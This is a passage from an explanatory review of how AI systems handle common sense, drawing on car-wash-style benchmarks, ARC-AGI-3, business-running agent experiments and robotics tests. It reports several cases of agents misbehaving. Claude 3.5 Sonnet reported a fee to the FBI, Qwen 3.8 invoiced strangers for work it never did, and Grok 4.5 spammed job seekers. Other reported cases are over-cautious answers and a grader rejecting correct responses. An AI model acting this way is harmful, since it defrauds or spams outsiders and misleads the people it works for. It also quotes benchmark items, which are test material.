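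The experiments suggest that models usually have the unstated fact but don't apply it to the question. This is the problem of relevance that troubled Bar-Hillel and Dennett. A language model doesn't have to search through a list of facts, but it still has to give weight to the right one. More training text about car washes would probably fix the car wash question but leave the model just as likely to overlook something about a different errand.

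### Requirements that don't apply

Telling models to check for hidden requirements may help if they underuse what they know, but it may also lead them to assume requirements that don't exist. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at a nearby car wash should walk, but a model that has learned to expect a hidden requirement may still say to drive. A test that asks only about washing the car cannot distinguish this model from one that understands the situation.

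Li, Zhang and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions. The versions differ in one detail, such as whether someone has to move a lamp or a couch that is too heavy to carry. The researchers kept a scenario only if trained human raters agreed on the right choice in both versions. The raters chose the more cautious option, such as driving, in 96% of cases where the situation required it and 10% of cases where it did not. These figures somewhat overstate human accuracy, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios.

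In July 2026, researchers tested ten models. All ten sometimes chose the cautious option when there was no need for it, in 12% to 39% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on one that didn't apply 18% of the time. GPT-5.4 acted on a requirement that didn't apply 31% of the time. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly better than the human raters at distinguishing cases where a requirement applied from cases where it didn't.

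This casts doubt on the remedies as well. The researchers tested four models with instructions to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a clear improvement, of about four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions made it apply unnecessary requirements more often and hardly changed how often it noticed real ones. Jo's four-part instruction might do better, but Jo tested it only on a question where driving was right, so an instruction that made the model answer "drive" every time would have scored 100%.

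Models can make the same mistake when they grade answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade responses to the versions in which the requirement did not apply, and gave it a note describing the requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct responses as wrong, but made no errors when it graded without the note.

### Newer models and fresh questions

The car wash question became so well known that developers may have trained later models on it, deliberately or not. In May 2026, Christopher Horrocks tried a version of it 51 times in ordinary chat apps for *The Carwash Test, Part II* and got 21 wrong answers. With the "thinking" setting off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 were right. Claude models did well, but Horrocks could not tell whether they reasoned better or had seen the question in training. The tests were informal,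 with one attempt for each combination of model and setting.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), published in March, covers a wider range of questions. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, each based on a different kind of trap. One category is about broken devices. For example, someone whose internet connection is down should phone the provider rather than search online for a solution. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, using extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%.

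Models scored lowest, averaging 40%, on questions of the car wash type and questions about what someone can see from a given position. In one question of the car wash type, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, so the owner should sail there rather than walk.

Extended thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points. It helped both models with questions about what people mean, such as recognising sarcasm. On questions about everyday physics, GPT-5.4's score fell by 27 points. But each category has only five questions, and Tang's totals imply three answers to each, so this drop is four answers out of 15. Tang also had no human baseline, so the three questions that no model ever answered correctly may just be bad questions.

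CORE-100 is a better test of whether success on the car wash question carries over to new errands, because the researchers fixed the scenarios before showing them to any model. Success carried over for Claude Opus 4.6, which had said to drive in all ten of Opper's repeats and was right every time on the 16 CORE-100 scenarios in which something had to be at the destination. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also right every time on those scenarios, while GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout got 28%. When the errand was having new tyres fitted across the street, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

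That is evidence that developers do more than fix one embarrassing example at a time, at least for the best models. But the same model's results vary greatly with the type of question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% on BrainBench's car wash category and only 27% on the requests from Wu and colleagues in which a tool lacked a necessary property. CORE-100 offers two options, one of them right, whereas Wu and colleagues wanted the model to object to the whole request. They also kept only requests that a strong model had failed, so their results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use.

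The newest models in these experiments date from around mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Those two score about as well as people on SimpleBench, so they would probably also do better than their predecessors on car wash questions, but they should still be tested on fresh pairs like those in CORE-100.

*HEARSAYBENCH*, an October 2026 study that includes a later model, tests 15 models on 400 scenarios about people's circumstances. It scores separately how well a response reflects the situation and how well it accounts for what the person can do in it. All 15 models did worse on the second score, by 24% on average. The gap was 28% to 37% for the four weakest models, 12% to 13% for three strong ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, and 5% for GPT-6.1-sol. Points on the two scales may not be equivalent, so a gap of 5% could mean very little. The differences between models are more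 informative and suggest that stronger models are getting better at using what they understand about a situation.

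## Can AI cope with an unfamiliar environment?

The car wash question describes the whole situation in a sentence or two and leaves out only what is obvious. Someone who starts a new job or opens an unfamiliar program is told much less and has to find out how things work by trying them. During 2026 AI systems became very good at this in small invented games, but they have done much worse at running shops and businesses.

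### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition, so developers cannot train on them.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI models states only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and how to reply.

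The designers deliberately left nearly all everyday knowledge out of the games. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no words, numbers or pictures of real things such as flowers, and green never means "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, and that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the controls. In later levels, players combine what they have learned.

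More than 450 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco, and each person had one attempt per game. Usually ten or more people played a game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. It therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, which is true of people as a group but not of most individuals. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 12 who tried another did.

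The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

```
level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²
```

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If it is 10, an AI system that takes 20 actions scores 25% for the level. One that takes 50 scores 4%, and the official tests stop it at that point. A system that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a limit. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

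This baseline is stricter than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of human play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### How the early models failed

The best model at the March launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning, and found three common kinds of failure.

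Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan.

Models also mistook the games for ones they had seen in training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. As in the car wash mistake, the model followed a familiar pattern despite details that made it the wrong one to follow.

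A model could complete a level without understanding why it had won. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false premise that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then drop it. In a game based on reflections, for example, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

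### From under 1% to 100%

Some of the confusion came from the test's harness, the software that shows a model its surroundings, carries out the actions it chooses and determines how much of the history it can see. ARC Prize's standard harness passed on a record of past moves and the model's replies, but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI found that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh at every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

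OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI obviously wanted a better score, but its argument is good, since a person doesn't forget the plan after each key press. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for this test.

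ARC Prize now publishes scores for both set-ups. It keeps the standard one because that set-up treats all companies' models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The following scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's other reports and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
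|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The set-up greatly affects the score, but it can't explain the whole rise. Under the standard conditions, with the same loss of memory, the best score went from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

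Oddly, GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the standard set-up with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. The other set-up preserves private reasoning, but that can hardly be its only advantage, because the model scored 96.7% there with no private reasoning. Summarising the history instead of losing part of it probably helped a lot too.

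When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they have understood a game. But Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

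Astra built a world model of each game in notes and programs that people can read. It wrote the notes in its own shorthand. In a game with adjustable coloured bars, it recorded which point on the grid to click to lengthen, shorten or rotate each bar, then planned with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, model the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what it saw.

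They also resemble Reiter's lists of everything that can change each property. Reiter's method needed a programmer who already knew the causes, whereas Astra found them by experiment. Experimenting was easier because a game has only a handful of actions, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Writing the rules down as a program had already worked for earlier models. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a program for every game, test it against what happened and use it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, although the researchers reran games where it had done badly and kept the better result. Much smaller systems can benefit too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model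 on a single graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses.

Some of these gains may be narrow. The public games are easier than the private ones, and a harness that suits one game may be useless in another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Companies may also train models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used their numerical code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, so memorising the public ones won't help much, but practising on thousands of other puzzle games might. People who take the test also have some experience of video games.

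There is a little evidence from outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the training data probably contained a good deal of relevant information.

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, and nothing moves while the player is thinking. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

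### Office work and shopkeeping

In TheAgentCompany, a simulated company from December 2024, the best agent completed 24% of its tasks. Agents browsed internal websites, wrote code and messaged colleagues played by other language models. The researchers blamed some failures, such as the answer.docx mistake, on a lack of common sense, and others on poor social skills. One agent asked a colleague whom it should meet next, received a name, and treated the task as finished without contacting that person. Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised the best score to about 30%, but models from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

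Running a business takes longer and leaves more decisions to the agent. In Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent manages a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it, but its runs varied widely. In one, it wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, decided to close the business, and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

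In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a small real shop in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for about $15, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. In a second phase, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly stopped losing money.

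*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a harder test, in which a Gemini agent called Mona took over a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. People made the coffee and sandwiches, and Mona gave them instructions through a messaging app. It arranged the electricity and internet connection, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to have any sandwiches. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, though some of that spending was on setting up.

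Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could see. That is plausible, since losing old moves did similar damage in ARC-AGI-3. Better memory might prevent a second order for gloves, but forgetting earlier orders would not explain the tomatoes unless Mona had also forgotten the menu. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs had found no clear link between an agent's breakdowns and when its memory filled up.

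### The latest business experiments

Newer agents are still unreliable at running a business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a start-up gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unwanted email that its providers blocked it, so it sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

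An adult given the same instruction would take for granted that they shouldn't bill strangers for nothing. Qwen 3.8 may not have understood this, may have known it but not applied it, as models often do with the car wash, or may have put the money first. The invoices don't prove which explanation is right, and only the first two would be failures of common sense.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a stricter contest that Andon Labs published in December 2026, with explicit rules against cold outreach and for easy refunds. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses without human help, and each business had $1,000 and a bank account. The models had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

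All 15 businesses lost money. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), counts 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude, which lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, lost only $89 per business and won. The organisers said it had calculated, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. By the contest's measure it was right, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. Claude tried harder, and its worst result on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page is a service printing same-day funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503.

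These losses are weaker evidence about common sense than the rubber gloves are, because few people could start a business and make a profit in 77 hours either. The contest had no human participants, so giving a few dozen people the same money, tools and deadline would provide a useful comparison.

### Why a perfect score in the games doesn't carry over

The games and the businesses both require an agent to explore, remember and plan. Otherwise they have little in common.

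| | ARC-AGI-3 | A small business |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A few keys, undo and clicks | Anything one can do by email, browser or bank card |
| Rules | Fixed, and the player can discover them | Partly up to customers, suppliers and officials, who can change their minds |
| Goal | Hidden, but the game confirms each completed level | Stated, but with most of its limits left unsaid |
| Feedback | Immediate, after every action | Often late, and sometimes absent |
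| Mistakes | Cost a few extra actions | Cost money, or annoy real people |
| Everyday knowledge | Almost none | Necessary throughout |

In a game, an agent can learn nearly everything it needs by experiment, because each experiment takes one action. Mona could also have learned by experiment how many gloves a small café uses, but only by buying gloves and waiting. Most adults would not need to do this because they have a rough idea of how many gloves a few people use in a week. Everyday knowledge saves people from a very large number of such experiments, including some they should never carry out. For example, an agent could learn from strangers' replies that they object to invoices for work nobody has done, but it would already have sent the invoices.

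## Can AI understand physical space and act in it?

Mona, the agent that ran the café in Stockholm, relied on its staff to find the bread knife and carry trays. To do this work itself, an AI system would have to understand the room, predict the effects of its movements, and make those movements. These abilities have developed unevenly. The best models of 2025 could interpret a single picture fairly well but lost track of a building after a video tour. By November 2026 a robot could sort parts in a car factory, but in tests Google DeepMind had published that July, a robot of the same kind failed to tie up a rubbish bag more than half the time.

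### Finding one's way from a video

After one walk through a friend's flat, most people could stand in the bedroom and point towards the kitchen. *GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do the same. A model watches a video tour of a simulated indoor scene. It then gets a new picture, taken from a spot off the tour's route, and a map outlining the walls and furniture. In one task it has to mark on the map where the new picture was taken, and in another it has to say which way the camera was pointing. In others it has to give the direction or distance of an object, such as an armchair, that appeared in the tour but is not in the new picture.

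The benchmark has 2,762 questions in 12 tasks, and the overall score is the average of the 12 task scores. An answer about direction earns full marks if it is within 15 degrees of the correct direction, two thirds if within 30, and one third if within 45. A random guess on these questions therefore scores about 17% on average.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
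| Match the tour to a realistic view from above | 23.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Match the tour to a bare floor plan | 24.7 | 43.3 | 52.3 | 85 |
| Mark the camera's position on the map | 16.5 | 22.3 | 37.5 | 84 |
| Give the direction the camera is pointing on the map | 15.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 85 |
| Give the direction of a named object that is out of view | 17.3 | 31.1 | 22.1 | 70 |
| Estimate the distance to a named object that is out of view | 20.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 41.5 |
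| **All 12 tasks** | **20.01** | **40.85** | **42.68** | **79.08** |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score of the 22 models. It could nearly always tell which view from above matched the tour, perhaps because the colours and furniture made the answer obvious. But it did hardly better than guessing when asked which way the camera was pointing. People answered only 20 questions per task, but their lead is far too large to be luck. Their average is lowered by the two distance tasks, because people are bad at estimating distances in metres. Without those tasks, people would score 86.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 45.9.

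Gemini 3 Pro does much better when the questions come as text. It scored about seven points below the human baseline on SimpleBench, compared with 36 points below on GST-Bench. The comparison is rough because SimpleBench covers more than space. Text is probably easier because whoever writes a spatial question has already picked out the few objects that matter and stated where they are. With a video, the model has to do this itself, from minutes of mostly irrelevant footage.

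Another experiment supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the new picture with one in which the object was visible, so the model no longer needed the tour. Gemini 3 Pro's score for direction rose from 22.1 to 61.2, and GPT-5's from 31.1 to 65.6. When they showed the unnecessary tour as well, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 46.4 and GPT-5's to 60.3. These models can evidently judge directions within one picture, but they have trouble combining many views into one layout. Irrelevant footage also distracts them, much as irrelevant numbers distracted the models that Wu and colleagues tested.

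Targeted training helps a great deal. The researchers generated similar questions from other simulated scenes and used them to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. Its overall score rose from 25.89 to 53.52, higher than any of the models without this training. Lack of practice may not fully explain the earlier low scores, though. Before the training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored below chance on direction even when the object was in plain view, so it may partly have learned how to express its answers. Even after training, it scored only 37.1 on the bare floor plans.

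General robotics training did not have the same effect. RoboBrain2.5-8B, a robotics model of the same size, scored 24.6, slightly less than the untrained Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such training mostly teaches a model about what is directly in front of it, such as where to grip an object.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and the 22 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026, 42.68 may be a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Some models from mid-2026 have been tested on ERQA, a set of questions about the kind of pictures a robot might have to interpret. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists scores of 78.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's model for directing robots, 67.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 43.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of understanding. But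 ERQA doesn't require a model to remember a building, so these scores don't show whether newer models have overcome the main difficulty in GST-Bench.

### Calculating what will happen

Even a robot with a perfect map has to predict what will happen when it touches something. The traditional way to do this on a computer is physics simulation. The program stores the position and speed of every object, calculates how they change over a very short time, and repeats the calculation from the result. For a cup that has just left the edge of a table, with steps of a hundredth of a second, the rule is roughly:

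```
new speed  = old speed + 9.8 × 0.01     (metres per second, downwards)
new height = old height − new speed × 0.01     (metres)
```

If the table is 75 centimetres high, the cup reaches the floor after about 39 steps, or 0.4 seconds. A full simulator also checks at each step whether objects are touching and calculates how they push each other.

Video games and engineering software rely on simulation, but it suits only some everyday problems. In a 2016 article on its limits, Davis and Marcus argued that simulation works best when the task is to predict something, complete information is available, the process is well understood in theory, and the range of scales in time and space is not extreme.

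Everyday reasoning often violates these conditions. Working out that someone stole the Mona Lisa means reasoning from a result back to its cause, whereas a simulation runs forward. McCarthy's audience did not know the exact shape of his water glass. The equations for a pin pushing into a carrot are much rougher than the excellent ones for billiard balls. As for scale, simulating an eight-hour walk with a sealed flask of soup, at the time step used for the cup, would take almost three million steps to establish that the soup is still in the flask. A person can infer this from one general fact, that a sealed container keeps its contents in.

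Programmers can partly make up for missing information by running a simulation many times with different guesses. If the glass breaks in nearly every run, its exact shape doesn't matter to the prediction. However, they still have to decide what to include. A simulation of only the table and the glass can't predict that the dog under the table will jump up.

Simulators are still very useful for producing training data because they record exactly where everything is. Zhang and colleagues used such records to calculate the right answers to their questions.

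### Learning from video what happens next

A system can also learn to predict from video, without anyone writing down equations. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers hid parts of each clip and trained the system to fill in what was missing. One network, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a second, the predictor, guesses the lists for the hidden pieces rather than their pixels. The system can therefore learn that a thrown ball comes down without having to guess the position of every leaf in the background.

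Such training covers what tends to happen, but not what a robot's own actions would cause. Meta's researchers therefore trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, along with records of how the arms moved. To set the robot a task, someone gives it a picture of the desired result. The system tries out many sequences of movements in the predictor and chooses by this rule:

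```
choose the movements that make the difference between
    the predicted summary after the movements and
    the summary of the goal picture
as small as possible
```

The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process. V-JEPA 2 picked up and put down objects this way in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It is a world model in the full sense because it predicts the results of the robot's own actions. But it worked only for short tasks, and a picture is an awkward way to express most everyday requests. For example, no single picture conveys "Put the milk back if it hasn't gone off."

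Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates images of a place that a user describes in words. The user can move around in it, and the model responds with 24 frames a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind gave few details of how it trained Genie 3, but the first Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of computer games without any record of which keys the players had pressed. One part of the system compared successive frames and labelled the change between them with one of eight codes. Another part learned to produce the next frame from the earlier frames and a code. The codes came to correspond to actions such as moving left or jumping.

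A robot could practise in a world like this without breaking anything. But the training rewards frames that look likely, and these can still be wrong. If a generated cup sometimes passes through a generated table, the robot may learn something false.

VBVR-Bench, from early 2026, tests whether video generators get such things right. Each generator receives a starting picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze, and fixed rules determine whether its video shows a correct solution. People scored about 97%, while OpenAI's Sora 2, the best general-purpose generator in the comparison, scored about 55%. The open-weight model Wan 2.2 improved from about 37% to 69% after the researchers trained it on a very large collection of similar tasks. As with GST-Bench, targeted training helped a lot but left the model well below people. Many of the tasks are visual puzzles, though, so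 a low score is only indirect evidence of how well a generator understands a real space such as a kitchen.

### From pictures to movement

Most of the robots in today's demonstrations use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Developers typically start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web. They then train it on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with its movements. In many of these recordings, a person controlled the robot remotely.

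*CLIFT* (2026) studies one of Google's smaller robot models on a humanoid. Two cameras in the robot's head supply a regular and a wide-angle image, and sensors report the positions of its upper-body joints, the tilt of its torso and its height. The model uses these inputs to produce the next 1.6 seconds of movement. It specifies the angle that each arm and hand joint should reach, but for the legs it specifies only how fast the robot should move and which way it should face. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, converts these instructions into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

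The model plans again only after the robot has carried out all 1.6 seconds of the previous plan. If the robot knocks a cup off a table, the cup may hit the floor before the model processes another image. People can't always catch a falling cup either, but they start to react much sooner.

Whatever the model has learned about cups or floors affects only which movements it produces and isn't stated explicitly in its output, so it is harder to find out why a robot failed than why a chatbot did.

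### Folding shirts and cooking a sweet potato

A robot that can do only what its training recordings show would need new recordings for every kitchen. Physical Intelligence, a start-up that develops AI for robots, designed the model described in *π0.7* (2026) to reuse its skills in new situations. It trained the model on data from many kinds of robot, from people, and from earlier models' own attempts, including bad ones. The company labelled these episodes by speed and quality so that the model could learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them when asked for good work. A small world model can also generate a picture for it of what the scene should look like after the next step.

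In one experiment, the company had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected shirt-folding data on a much smaller robot, but none on these arms. The UR5e is heavy and its grippers are imprecise, so the model could not just copy the smaller robot's movements. It still folded shirts consistently.

Physical Intelligence also asked the people who had collected the original data to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of experience operating robots, but had never folded shirts with these arms. The model succeeded as often as they did. This is impressive, but these were the people's first attempts. They would presumably have improved after a few more shirts, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have improved as quickly.

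The air fryer trial was less successful. The company had not collected demonstrations of the task. Told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the task one step at a time. After several such sessions, the company used the instructions to train a second model, which gave the steps in place of the person. The robot could now do the task on its own, without anyone having controlled its arms by hand.

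Physical Intelligence searched the training data for anything similar and found two episodes in which a robot pushed or moved the basket of an air fryer, and some recordings of a different robot from a public collection. The company concludes that the model combines skills from different tasks, as a language model combines parts of different texts. The trial supports this, but the robot still needed coaching. It could make most of the necessary movements, since it opened the basket and put the potato in when a person coached it, but it didn't put them together on its own. Almost any language model can list the steps for using an air fryer, so the problem seems to be the same as with the car wash, where a system has knowledge but doesn't apply it. The person may also have helped by noticing when a step had failed, and the trial doesn't separate that help from the benefit of being told the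 steps in order.

### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind divides the work differently. In its July 2026 release, one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans the steps and keeps track of progress. A second, Gemini Robotics 2, turns each step into movement. A smaller version of the second can run on the robot without an internet connection. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration with Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik. Told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. DeepMind's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body.

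*Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, lists the success rates that DeepMind also published for 11 kinds of task. The same trained model controlled all three set-ups.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
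| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Put together sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | General picking up and putting down | 74.2% |

All five percentages for the SharpaWave hands are multiples of four, as they would be if each task was attempted 25 times. If so, the difference between 36% and 44% is only two attempts, which is too small to be meaningful, while the difference between 36% and 92% is too large to be chance. A healthy adult would succeed at nearly all these tasks nearly every time, and much faster. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to get faster.

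An improved version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. Compared with the earlier model, its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The July figure for a dustpan task was 32%, so the two tests probably used different set-ups, and their results should not be treated as one series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with failing the dustpan task almost half the time.

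The most practical result came from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of trials or how long the work took.

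The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as one success. If it refers to single brackets, and errors are independent, a robot filling a container with 20 of them would get every one right only about 44% of the time. If it refers to whole containers, the robot is much more reliable. Either way, a factory is easier for a robot than a home, because engineers can decide in advance where the bins go and what is in them.

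### What holds robots back?

A failed task can have several causes, and a better language model would fix only some of them. Google's tests of its planning model, ER 2, help to separate failures of reasoning from failures of movement. Utomo reports a score of 74.0% when ER 2 instructed a person controlling a robot remotely, 60.0% when it instructed a model controlling a real robot, and 42.9% when it instructed a model controlling a simulated one.

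Replacing the person with a model lowered the score on a real robot by 14 points. Poorer movements explain some of that drop, but not necessarily all of it, because a person can also interpret a vague instruction or recover from a bad grasp. Even with a person's help, the system fell 26 points short of a perfect score, and some of these failures must come from the planning or the robot itself.

Reasoning failures can disappear quickly. ER 2's predecessor, from April 2026, followed safety instructions only 47.2% of the time, less often than general models such as Claude Opus 5. ER 2 followed them 97.9% of the time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes it stopping a humanoid when someone came near and letting it resume only once the area was clear. But ER 2 scored 93.0% at detecting people within a metre, which is not good enough for a heavy machine that works among people.

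The light bulbs are the best example of a failure of dexterity. The same robot, hand and model did both tasks, and it is hard to believe that the model understood how to take a bulb out but not how to put one in. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the hand has to keep it lined up with the socket while turning it. Moravec's paradox is about skills of this kind.

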